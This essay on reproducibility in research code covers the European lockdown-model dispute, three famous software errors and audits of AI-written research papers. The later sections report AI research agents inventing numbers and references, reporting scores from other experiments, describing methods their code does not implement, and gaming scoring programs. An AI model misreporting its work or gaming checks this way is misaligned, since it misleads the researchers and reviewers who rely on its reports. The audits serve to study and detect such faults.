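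Chin and colleagues then combined mobility and the measures in a third model. With data up to 5 May, only mobility and the events ban had clear effects. With data up to 12 July, lockdown also had a clear effect. Estimates from the original formula were also less stable than you would expect from the published interval. When Greece, the Netherlands and Portugal were added, the estimated average cut in R from lockdown fell from 80% to 73%, and with the longer period it fell to 64%.

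Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues concluded in their December 2020 preprint that the claimed benefits of lockdown "appear grossly exaggerated". This goes beyond their evidence. With R at 1.11, an epidemic grows by roughly 70% over five rounds of infection, about a month, whereas at 0.68 it shrinks by 85%. R might or might not have kept falling without a lockdown, and a model that only follows movement cannot show why people stayed at home. In Belgium, France and Spain, R was well above 1 when lockdown began, even in the mobility model. Those three countries account for about 55,000 of the 130,000 deaths in Eglen's regenerated table. The published version, *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions are Non-Robust and Highly Model-Dependent* (2021), concludes more cautiously that the impact of lockdown is "uncertain and highly model dependent".

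They also criticised the estimate that 3.1 million deaths were averted. In the introduction to the preprint, they wrote that Flaxman's team had credited lockdown with averting these deaths, but the sentence they later quote from Nature credits "intervention" in general. Their point about movement does weaken the estimate. The team's comparison assumes that without government measures people would have carried on as normal until the virus had spread through the population. If many would have stayed at home anyway, governments averted fewer deaths, and the interval of 2.8 to 3.5 million does not account for that possibility. Flaxman's team accepted in its reply that Sweden had relied on voluntary distancing and that the dates of official measures were not enough to fully explain its epidemic.

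Wood tested the assumption that R changes only on the days governments act. He replaced the steps in the team's model with a smooth curve and fitted it to UK deaths. In this version, fatal infections began to decline before the lockdown of 24 March. A separate method with fewer assumptions gave the same result, and it put Sweden's decline only a day or two after the UK's. A smooth curve can't drop overnight, so it may start falling too early if the real change was sudden. Wood considered that risk, and he reports that later estimates from the main UK infection surveys support his result.

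### Certificates for contradictory answers

All four groups made their code public. A codechecker with a day or two of computing time could probably have rerun the original model, the critics' modified copy, the mobility model and Wood's smooth version, and issued a certificate for each. The certificates would not have contradicted one another, because each would confirm only that one program reproduced its reported numbers. But in the measures model, R in the UK falls from 3.39 to 0.68 at lockdown, while in the mobility model it had already fallen to 1.11 when lockdown began, so the two models cannot both be right.

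The disagreement is hard to attribute to a bug. Apart from the date in Spain, none of these critics accuses the team of a programming mistake. They object to the country-specific term, the steps in R and the decision to leave out movement, all of which the team chose deliberately and described in the paper or the code. These choices belong to the fourth question, whether the method suits the research question.

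The public code still helped the critics. It let Soltesz and colleagues change one term and rerun the model, and Chin and colleagues, who accuse the team of selective reporting, also congratulate it for its openness. The criticism started from a rerun, but the critics exposed the problem by changing the code and seeing how far the answer moved, much as happens in studies that give one dataset to many analysts.

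### What later studies found

Later work has not settled how much of the fall in R was due to lockdown. Brauner and colleagues, in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, used data from 41 countries, where the order and spacing of measures varied more. They estimated that a stay-at-home order had only a modest effect, smaller than that of limiting gatherings to nine people, closing schools and universities, or closing high-exposure businesses. This estimate is not directly comparable with the 81% because the two studies categorised measures differently. Flaxman's team had no separate category for closing businesses, so its "lockdown" probably includes part of what Brauner's team counted under other headings.

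*Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* compares three common approaches on the same American data, which gave quite different estimates. Methods that didn't use a comparison group, such as places that had not yet introduced the measure, tended to overstate the effects because people were also changing their behaviour voluntarily. This supports the objection that Chin and colleagues raised against the 3.1 million figure, although the American data can't show how large the overstatement was in Europe.

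Some modellers now report how much their results change when they change their assumptions. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*, a study of Europe's second wave, includes 17 sensitivity analyses covering 86 variations of the model and data. Its authors argue that nobody should base policy on estimates that are highly sensitive to modelling assumptions. The 2020 estimate for lockdown alone was too sensitive to meet that standard.

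Literature reviews are cautious about numerical estimates. *The methodologies to assess the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions during COVID-19* found that about five meta-analyses had each covered a different set of studies, and attributes this to the wide variation in methods. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, a review of evidence from four countries, explains that the effects are hard to estimate because governments introduce measures in response to rising cases, combine them in many different ways, and cannot assign most of them at random. A more recent review of UK measures, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, reports mainly the direction of each effect, partly because many of the modelling studies gave no numerical estimates with confidence intervals.

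Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands* by estimating the combined effect of the measures in force at a given time, without trying to divide it among them.

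## Three software errors and how each was found

The dispute over the European lockdown estimates was about modelling choices, and modellers still disagree about some of them. Software errors are easier to judge, because the people who made them usually accept them once they are found. Errors in structural biology, economics and chemistry stayed in the literature for three to five years before anyone exposed them. Rerunning the analyses on the original computers would have revealed none of these errors, and rerunning them on a different computer would have revealed only the one in chemistry.

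### Protein structures in the mirror

Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute in California studied transporters, the proteins that carry molecules across cell membranes. In 2001 it published the structure of MsbA, a transporter from the bacterium *E. coli*. By 2005 it had published four more papers on MsbA and on EmrE, an unrelated transporter that pumps drugs out of bacteria. According to The Scientist's *Retracted structures*, other papers cited these five more than 720 times.

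To find a protein's structure, crystallographers fire X-rays through a crystal of it and record a pattern of spots. The spots come in pairs of nearly equal brightness. Heavy atoms such as mercury, soaked into the crystal, make one spot in each pair slightly brighter, and crystallographers use this difference to tell whether the pattern came from the protein or from its mirror image. The home-made program that Chang's laboratory used to convert the brightness readings for later steps swapped the two readings in every pair.

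The next programs still produced a readable map from the swapped data, and Jeffrey (2009) explains why in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*. The software that locates the heavy atoms cannot distinguish an arrangement from its mirror image, so crystallographers try both and keep the one that gives a readable map of the protein. If the data are swapped, the wrong arrangement gives the readable map, and the map shows a mirror-image protein.

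Jeffrey tested this on two proteins unrelated to Chang's work. He wrote a small program that swapped the pairs, then ran the same standard software on the original and swapped data. The usual quality measures were almost identical, and so were the maps, except that one was the mirror image of the other. A second software package gave the same result. Rewriting the later steps of the analysis would therefore not have exposed the error. Only someone who redid the conversion with a different program would have had a chance of finding it.

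A sharp map reveals the mistake. In Jeffrey's better example, with a resolution of 1.8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), the atoms fitted only if the protein consisted of D-amino acids, the mirror images of the ones that cells normally use. Chang's maps of MsbA had resolutions of 4.5 and 4.2 ångströms, and at 4.5 Jeffrey found it very difficult to see which way a protein's spiral sections turned.

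The laboratory then built an ordinary protein into a mirror-image map, which put essentially every atom in the wrong place. The model fitted poorly and had a high free R factor, which measures how badly a model disagrees with measurements that the researchers kept out of the fitting. Chang's group attributed the high value for MsbA to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 overlapping copies of the protein at once, which lowered the value by 7 percentage points, into the normal range for blurry structures. Jeffrey concluded that the group had focused more on getting a publishable value than on checking how well the model matched the map.

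Rerunning all of this on the laboratory's computers or any others would have reproduced the published structure, because the program swapped the pairs every time. Jeffrey reports that the program's source code was unavailable, so an outside codechecker would probably have started from the converted data, in which the pairs were already swapped.

New data did not reveal the error either. The laboratory grew and measured new crystals but processed the readings with the same program, which repeated the error for both proteins. The resulting papers shared one mistake, so they did not independently confirm each other.

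Other researchers had reasons to doubt Chang's structures. *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE* (Korkhov and Tate, 2009) points out that his two EmrE structures were completely different from one that another group had already obtained with an electron microscope. The Scientist quotes a researcher who looked at Chang's structure and "knew it was wrong but couldn't prove why". Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Switzerland settled the matter in September 2006, when they published the structure of Sav1866, a relative of MsbA. It should have resembled Chang's MsbA structure but didn't.

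Chang went back to his program and found the swap. In Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, Chang blames about ten lines of code and says he never questioned the program's output at the time. Chang, Roth and colleagues (2006) withdrew the *Science* papers that December in *Retraction*, and notices in other journals covered the rest in 2007. Jeffrey advises using widely tested software for routine steps. This is good advice, since someone is more likely to notice a mistake in a program that thousands of laboratories use.

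This kind of check can also be slow. Five years passed before anyone published a related structure good enough to contradict the one for MsbA, and a similar error in a protein with no well-studied relatives might have gone undetected for longer.

### Fifteen rows out of twenty

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", part of which covered 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. They grouped each country's years by its public debt relative to its GDP (the value of everything it produces in a year) and averaged economic growth in each group. When debt was above 90% of GDP, the economies shrank by 0.1% a year on average.

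The number was alarming at a time when many governments were borrowing heavily after the financial crisis. LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity*, a blog post by one of the paper's critics, names the American congressman Paul Ryan, the British chancellor George Osborne and the European commissioner Olli Rehn among the politicians who cited it.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result for a class and could not. He asked them for their working spreadsheet, and they sent it. In *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) reported coding errors, the exclusion of available data, and an unusual way of weighting the countries. They calculated average growth of 2.2% for countries with public debt above 90% of GDP.

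The coding error is easy to follow. The spreadsheet had one row per country, and a formula at the bottom averaged the column. It covered 15 of the 20 rows, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Only seven of the remaining countries had years with debt above 90%, and their average growth in those years was entered as follows:

| Country | Growth with debt above 90% of GDP (% a year) |
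|---|---|
| Greece | 2.9 |
| Ireland | 2.4 |
| Italy | 1.0 |
| Japan | 0.7 |
| New Zealand | −7.9 |
| United Kingdom | 2.4 |
| United States | −2.0 |

These add up to −0.5, and dividing by seven gives −0.07, which rounds to the published −0.1.

New Zealand's figure comes from a single year, 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6% (someone had copied this as 7.9%). The country also had debt above 90% from 1946 to 1949, and it grew quickly in three of those four years. Reinhart and Rogoff did not include those years, although the data existed. With all five years, New Zealand's average growth is 2.6%. Early years for Australia and Canada were missing too.

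The weighting made this worse. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged by country, so New Zealand's one bad year counted as much as the 19 years in which Britain had high debt. Herndon and his co-authors counted each year in each country once, which made 110 observations. Correcting the calculation step by step gives:

| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| As published | −0.1% |
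| Formula covers all 20 countries | 0.3% |
| Missing years restored | 1.9% |
| Each year in each country counts once | 2.2% |

The spreadsheet error, which got most of the attention, changed the average by less than half a percentage point. That change came entirely from leaving out Belgium, the only omitted country with high-debt years left in the data.

How much each of the other two corrections adds depends on their order. If the weighting is changed before the missing years are restored, average growth reaches 1.9%, and restoring the years adds only another 0.3 points. This is because either correction is enough to stop one year in New Zealand from dominating the result. Putting just one of the errors (the slip, the exclusions or the weighting) back into the corrected calculation would lower average growth by only about a quarter of a point.

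Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error straight away. They denied selecting data to suit their argument, and said the early post-war figures were recent additions to their dataset that they had not yet checked. They defended counting countries equally, arguing that otherwise a few countries with long spells of high debt would dominate. They also said their paper had reported medians, which showed a much smaller drop in growth of about one percentage point. Even in the critics' figures, they added, growth was lower when debt was higher.

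The defence of the weighting is partly reasonable, because equal weights give 1.9% with complete data, which is close to 2.2%. But it does not justify −0.1%, which depends on both the equal weights and the missing years. The point about medians is better, since one terrible year affects a median much less than a mean. Herndon and colleagues replied in the journal version of their paper that the same problems had distorted the medians too, though by less. The argument continued into January 2014, when Pollin (2014) answered criticism of the reanalysis in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*.

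Neither average shows whether high debt slows an economy. Slow growth also raises the debt-to-GDP ratio, because GDP is the denominator, so the two would be linked even if debt did no harm.

The formula error relates to the second of the five questions, whether the code does what the paper describes. The missing years relate to the third, since a reader would assume that the averages used all the available data for the 20 countries. The weighting relates to the fourth, which is about method, and economists can reasonably disagree about it.

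The spreadsheet would have given −0.1% on any computer, and a codechecker would have been right to certify it. Herndon found the problem because he rebuilt the calculation from the data and got a different answer. He couldn't know whose mistake it was until he could click on the cell in the spreadsheet and see which rows the formula covered.

### The same script on four operating systems

Chemists often identify a molecule by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures a chemical shift for each carbon and hydrogen atom. The shift, given in parts per million (ppm), depends on the atom's surroundings. If several structures are possible, a chemist can calculate the shifts each would produce and choose the structure whose shifts are closest to the measured ones.

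In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published a guide to this method in *Nature Protocols*, with Python scripts to handle the arithmetic. A flexible molecule keeps changing between several shapes, so the calculation has to average over them. A separate chemistry program writes two files for each shape, one with its energy and one with its chemical shifts. The scripts give each shape a weight proportional to exp(−*E*/*RT*), where *E* is the shape's energy above the lowest one, *T* is the temperature and *R* is the gas constant, so low-energy shapes count for more. They then multiply each shape's shifts by its weight and add up the results.

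Suppose a molecule has two shapes, and the second has 1 kilocalorie per mole more energy than the first. At room temperature the weights are 84% and 16%. If a carbon atom has a shift of 70 ppm in the first shape and 71 ppm in the second, the average is 70.16 ppm. If the script pairs each energy with the wrong shift file, it prints 70.84 ppm instead.

On some computers, the original script paired energy files with the wrong shift files. It matched them by their position in a list, so the first energy file went with the first shift file, and so on. It relied on the operating system to list both sets in the same order. Windows did, but Python doesn't guarantee the order, which depends on the file system. Willoughby later said that the operating system had handled the sorting when he wrote the script.

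Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors In More Than 100 Published Studies* describes how the problem was found in 2019. Philip Williams's group at the University of Hawaiʻi was trying to identify compounds from a cyanobacterium, a photosynthetic microbe. Yuheng Luo, a graduate student working with the chemist Rui Sun, reran the group's calculations to check them and got different numbers. Other students ran the script on their own computers and found that the answer changed with the operating system.

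Neupane, Neupane and colleagues (2019) reported the flaw along with the new compounds in *Characterization of Leptazolines A-D, Polar Oxazolines from the Cyanobacterium Leptolyngbya sp*. According to Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts may have affected hundreds of studies*, their tests gave correct results on Windows 10 and macOS Mavericks, and wrong ones on Ubuntu (a version of Linux) and macOS Mojave. Mojave is newer than Mavericks, so a chemist who upgraded an old Mac could have gone from right answers to wrong ones without changing the script.

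Chemistry World reported that the errors in the Hawaiian data were below 1 ppm. But each compound had eight possible arrangements of its atoms in space that were hard to tell apart by NMR, so small errors could matter. In other molecules, the script could pair very different shapes and produce larger errors. Nobody knows how many published structures are wrong. Vice counted 158 papers that cited the 2014 guide, but some never used the script, and chemists rarely say which operating system they used.

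In the corrected script, *nmr-data_compilation.py* by Willoughby, Luo and Sun, a new line first sorts the file names. A new function then compares the numbers in the names of each pair of files and stops the program if they don't match. The function is the more valuable change because it protects against a wrong pairing whatever the cause. Willoughby welcomed the discovery, and *Nature Protocols* published an *Addendum* (2020) to the guide.

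This case best shows the value of rerunning code. Luo found the error by repeating the group's calculation and comparing the numbers, without needing to understand the chemistry or suspect the script. The results differed because his computer happened to sort files differently.

### Rerunning in the same environment or a different one

If Luo had used the same computer as his colleagues, his numbers would have matched theirs. A codechecker testing whether code gives the published numbers should start with the original operating system and software versions, because this removes most of the innocent reasons for a mismatch. Containers make this much easier, but they can also preserve a fault. Suppose a chemist had published wrong shifts from Ubuntu and supplied a container built on Ubuntu. If the code read the files in the same order for the codechecker, it would reproduce the wrong shifts,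 and the certificate would correctly state that the code gives the published numbers.

Rerunning code in a different environment is a stricter test than rerunning it in the same one. If the numbers still match, the result probably doesn't depend on something peculiar to the first machine. If they don't, the codechecker has to find out why, and the cause will often be harmless, as with the rounding differences in CovidSim.

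The codechecker also cannot tell from the numbers which machine is right. The Hawaiian team's four systems split two against two, so there was no majority result, and the team had to look at how the script paired its files.

This extra run takes little time for a script that finishes in seconds, but volunteers may reasonably skip it for a longer analysis like the European lockdown model, which took Eglen six hours. Authors could do part of the checking themselves by including a small test with a known answer. A reader's comment under LWN's *Distribution quote of the week* (2019) suggests that users of the NMR script should have been able to run such a test before trying their own data. The test would have to run on the user's computer, since the script gave correct answers on some systems and its original authors might never have seen it fail. The test molecule would also need several shapes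 with clearly different energies and shifts, or a wrong pairing would barely change the result.

Running the code on a different machine would not have exposed Chang's error or Reinhart and Rogoff's, because neither depended on the computer. Reading the code could have caught all three errors. The faulty parts were small: about ten lines in Chang's program, one spreadsheet formula, and a missing instruction to sort a list. But a reader with no reason to suspect an error would have had to notice them among hundreds of lines that worked. The people who found them already knew that two results disagreed and were looking for the reason.

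| Error | Rerun on the authors' set-up | Rerun on another machine | What caught it | Question that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped pairs in Chang's program | Same wrong structure | Same wrong structure | A conflicting structure from another laboratory, after which Chang checked his program | 2. Does the code do what the paper says? |
| Omitted rows in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet | −0.1% growth | −0.1% growth | A reimplementation that disagreed, followed by a reading of the spreadsheet | 2. Does the code do what the paper says? |
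| Unsorted files in the Willoughby–Hoye script | Same shifts, right or wrong | Different shifts on some operating systems | A rerun on different computers, followed by a look at how the script paired its files | 1. Does the code produce the reported output? |

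## What audits of AI-produced research have found

People wrote the faulty programs behind the protein structures, growth averages and chemical shifts. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write research code too. An AI scientist system uses them to plan a study, write and run the code, and draft the paper. Since early 2025, several groups have compared papers from such systems with the files behind them, and a group at Google reran the code from dozens of papers.

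### How a system produces a study

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced its AI Scientist in 2024. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) divides the system's work into four stages:

1. It generates research ideas from a description of the problem and some starting code.
2. It writes and runs Python programs to test an idea, compares the results with existing methods, and revises the programs.
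3. It analyses the results and draws figures and tables.
4. It writes a complete paper, from the abstract to the references.

Before running Sakana's AI Scientist, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*) had to supply a working experiment, a plotting script, a statement of the research goal and some first ideas, all in a set format. General-purpose coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which let a language model edit files, run commands and act on the results, need less preparation.

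An AI system's research run can leave behind every version of the code, the output files, the prompts and the experiments the system abandoned. A checker needs the final code, the data and the seeds to rerun the final analysis. Finding out how the system arrived at that analysis also requires the execution trace, a step-by-step record of what the system did.

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed what developers make public. They screened 125 candidate works and examined 24 runnable systems in detail. Developers had released the code for 20 of the 24 systems (83%), but the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 9 (38%). The 24 are not a random sample, and five come from neighbouring fields such as chemistry. The release figures are among the firmer ones in the survey, because the two people who coded the systems agreed more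 often about what developers had released than about matters such as how a system chose its results.

### Sakana's AI Scientist under test

Beel and colleagues asked the AI Scientist for ways to reduce the energy use of a small program that learns to predict film ratings. The system proposed ten ideas, and the team added two. Five of the twelve experiments never ran because the system could not fix its coding errors. It wrote papers about the other seven.

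One experiment concerned cross-validation, which estimates how well a model predicts by splitting the data into parts and testing the model on each part in turn. A variant called e-fold cross-validation uses fewer parts to save energy. The system planned to try 2, 3, 4 and 5 parts, but its code always used 2. It also didn't rerun the ordinary version for comparison. In the results, the variant performed better than the ordinary version. Beel and colleagues call this impossible, because the variant can save energy but cannot improve performance, yet rerunning the code would have produced the same result.

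Four of the seven papers contained incorrect or invented numbers, either in the settings or in the results. Another claim of success was based on a training time of 115 seconds instead of 116, even though memory use went up. The paper did not consider whether one second was more than ordinary variation between runs.

This small test used one dataset and a language model from May 2024, which is now very old. Coding errors that stop an experiment from running are less prominent in the later audits, which used much stronger models.

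### Seventy-five papers rerun

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these audits that reran the code. The researchers gave five systems, all using the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same five problems in computer engineering, such as finding the cheapest way to move data between cloud servers. Each system tried each problem three times and wrote a paper each time, for a total of 75 papers.

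The team ran the submitted code through each problem's official scoring program and compared the score with the one in the paper. Unlike Eglen's certificates, this audit had a stated tolerance. The team ran each scoring program five times and allowed a gap of 1% or three standard deviations, whichever was larger. If the scores averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the paper's score could be off by 1.5%. The team left out one problem because its score includes running time, which differs between computers. That left 12 papers per system.

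The audit also used language models to compare each paper's description of its method with the code, and searched academic databases for every reference.

| System | Score reproduced | Described method matches code | References that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 (Sakana) | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 159 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 196 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 42 of 201 |
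| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 | 21 of 222 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 337 |

The team designed ScientistOne, its own system, to satisfy these checks, so its first place needs independent confirmation. People checked every flagged score and reference, but only a sample of the judgments about methods. Meng and colleagues advise against comparing Sakana's method figure with the others, because the system's design did not fit the problems.

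Rerunning the code exposed 18 mismatches in 60 papers, and the causes varied. In four of Sakana's seven failures, the paper reported a score from one experiment, but the system submitted code from another. One paper reported a score of 25.39, but its code scored 22.79, and the team traced the higher number to a side experiment recorded in a results file. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, but in one of the four cases the paper's score was worse than the code's, which suggests that the system sometimes mixed up its results when writing the paper.

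Other mismatches had more innocent causes. Two Sakana programs tuned their settings only when a certain environment variable was set, and the rerun set it differently. One of them scored 26.26 with tuning and 22.34 without. Five AutoResearchClaw programs relied on helper files that were missing from the submission. A few scores changed by 2–3% because nobody had fixed the random seed.

A score can reproduce even when the paper describes the wrong method, as happened with several DeepScientist papers. Ten of the system's 15 papers described a fundamentally different algorithm from the one in the code. The team reran 12 of the papers, leaving out the three on one problem, so at least seven of the ten were rerun. Only one of the 12 reruns failed, so at least six papers had a score that reproduced and a method section that was wrong.

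Even ScientistOne produced a paper whose score reproduced exactly but whose description of the method was wrong. Its authorship stage described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was an ordinary routing procedure that never called a language model.

A program that games the scoring can also produce a matching score. One problem asked for a way to arrange tables so that a language model could reuse more of the text it had already processed. AI-Researcher's program moved values between columns within each row, which raised the score but scrambled the table. DeepScientist's program used the same trick, but only two of the five language-model judges flagged it, so the audit did not count it.

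### Numbers from the wrong experiment

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three coding agents each wrote 39 papers across 13 areas of computer science. Two members of the research team then checked every paper by hand against the agent's code, logs and output files, without rerunning the code.

| Agent | Papers with results that don't match the files | Papers with invented references |
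|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% |

The agents ran under the same light guidance, so the large spread between them suggests that quoting a single error rate for AI-written papers makes little sense. A low mismatch rate also did not mean the research was good. Codex's main weakness was running experiments too small to support a conclusion, often with one small dataset and one model. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would get into a leading conference.

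An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference (5.42). The average fell by 0.85 when AI reviewers could also open the code and logs.

The hand check shows whether the paper agrees with the saved output but, unlike a rerun, it doesn't show whether the code would produce that output again.

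Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, looked more closely at how the numbers go wrong. They used *Into the Unknown*, a set of 15 open research problems that nine agents had each attempted. A language model judged the integrity of the 135 resulting papers, and only 21 passed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run.

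Suppose an agent trains a small model that scores 81% and a large one that scores 85%, then reports 85% for the small model. A codechecker who reruns everything will see 85% in the output and will notice the mistake only if they check which model it belongs to. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried an automated test that only checked whether a reported value appeared anywhere in the files, and it accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. CODECHECK's minimum requirement, that the code generates the expected files, would not catch these errors either.

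The figure of 21 passes is uncertain, because a second judge with a different model and set-up passed twice as many papers as the first on a sample of 30.

### Two rejected papers with a script that reproduces them

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could answer a real research question. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question of each paper, six days, $3,000 in language-model credit, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work.

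The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents also wrote a single script to reproduce every result. If the script works as described, a codechecker could certify both papers.

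The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, mostly for reasons that a rerun could not have revealed.

The first question was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent chose five traits, including "cheerful" and "verbose", without a principled reason, and its results did not hold for a set of ten. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. The reviewer, David Africa, suspected this was circular, because a model trained on cheerful text may score high just by picking up the vocabulary. He also found that the paper's own comparison showed no advantage over an existing method, and that its dense, hedged writing obscured what the agent had done.

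The second question was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should sound when new data have changed so much that the model's accuracy drops. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not help, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, agreed from his own experience that those particular signals don't work, but he called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The alarm that the agent recommended instead was close to two published methods. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

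Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The main agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, and they caught five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported a result. Nguyen called the second paper's honesty commendable but gave it the lowest possible score.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to guard against a problem with one model or its tools. That agent found a real dataset but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. The team plans to test newer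 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### Eleven improvements without an independent run

Suwannik (2026), in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, gave Claude Code eleven published algorithms from different fields and asked it to beat their reported performance. The agent first had to reproduce the original result, then make up to 20 attempts to improve on it, stopping at the first success. It reported an improvement in all eleven cases, each within a working day.

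Suwannik accepted these reports without running the code outside Claude Code or reading it line by line. He acknowledges this and calls the results preliminary. The agent had run the programs, but nobody else confirmed that they gave the reported numbers. Checking would usually have been quick, because he had mostly looked for algorithms that could run within 30 seconds.

He did find another kind of fault. In one case the agent had misidentified the dataset files, and in another it had used a synthetic dataset, without warning him that anything needed checking. In a network-security study, the original simulation software was proprietary, so the agent wrote a simplified substitute. The reported success rate more than doubled, but the new figure came from the substitute and 50 test networks, while the published one came from the original software and 200. A rerun would confirm the new figure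 without testing whether the comparison was fair.

### Which faults a rerun would catch

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) summarises another audit, in which Luo and colleagues (2025) examined two open-source AI scientist systems. They found four faults: choice of favourable tests, overlap between training and test data, misuse of performance measures, and selection of results after the fact. They needed the code and logs to find these faults, which someone reading only the paper would easily overlook. The table sorts the faults from all the audits by the five questions.

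| Fault | Found by | Question that fails | Would a rerun catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score comes from a different experiment than the released code | Meng and colleagues | 1. Reported output | Yes |
| Number in the files belongs to another model, measure or run | Alfaqeeh and colleagues | 1. Reported output | Only if the checker matches each number to its run |
| Missing helper files, unfixed seeds | Meng and colleagues | 1. Reported output | Yes |
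| Paper describes a different algorithm | Meng and colleagues | 2. Code and paper | No |
| Number of parts stuck at 2 | Beel and colleagues | 2. Code and paper | No |
| Wrong or synthetic dataset | Suwannik | 3. Data | No |
| Test data overlap with training data | Luo and colleagues | 3. Data | No |
| Hand-picked traits, circular measure | Kirgis and colleagues | 4. Method | No |
| Experiments too small for the conclusion | Zhang and colleagues, Kirgis and colleagues | 4. Method | No |
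| Program games the scoring | Meng and colleagues | 4. Method | No |
| Best result chosen after the fact | Luo and colleagues | 4. Method | No |
| General claim from a few failed signals | Kirgis and colleagues | 5. Claim about the world | No |

Some faults could go in two rows. For example, overlapping training and test data is also a flaw in the method. Invented references don't fit any of the five questions, because they concern what earlier researchers found, and rerunning the code doesn't check the bibliography.

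Rerunning is still useful. Meng's team found mismatches in 30% of the papers it reran, and Zhang's hand check found mismatches in more than a third. Many AI-written papers fail even the easiest of the five questions, so it would help a journal that received them to rerun the code first. The second question is harder to settle by rerunning because, as Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *AI for Auto-Research*, generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. The DeepScientist papers are a clear example.

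Code that isn't robust may also show no sign of a problem. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* cites a study that found that 35% of the code written by language models was less robust than human code, mostly because it lacked checks for unusual conditions. The correction to the NMR script added such a check.

### No author to question

Research by people can have the same faults. A doctoral student could have produced Suwannik's substitute simulation, and Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet also didn't do what readers would assume. But several researchers argue that checking an AI's work is a different task from checking a person's.

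Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that a reader can question a human analyst, but people often read an agent's report without seeing the code or logs behind it. CODECHECK depends on conversation with authors to get past missing files and unclear instructions. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a similar process in which authors declare which results their code should reproduce, an AI agent checks the code, and a human reviewer approves any requests for clarification or repair. The authors then respond, and the agent checks the revised code.

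In Meng's audit, five AutoResearchClaw programs were missing helper files. A codechecker normally resolves this kind of failure with one email, but here there was nobody to ask. The audit ran the programs without the files and got scores that differed from the papers'.

Suwannik, who used the system, could say which prompts he gave and which datasets he rejected, but he could not vouch for the details of code he had not read line by line.

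The checker could also ask the model, but its answer would be weak evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached an answer, and that research agents may defend explanations that their own data contradict. Human authors also misremember, but they can usually recall some details they did not write down.

Good logs can make up for much of this. Beel and colleagues argue that a machine can record every prompt, code change and abandoned run, which people rarely do, and they want this record published with the paper. Meng's team had no author to ask about the score of 25.39, but it found the side experiment that produced it. With a full trace, a checker may learn more about a machine's study than about most human ones. But most developers surveyed by Ding and colleagues had released neither seeds nor traces.

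### Calls that may not repeat and runs that cost too much

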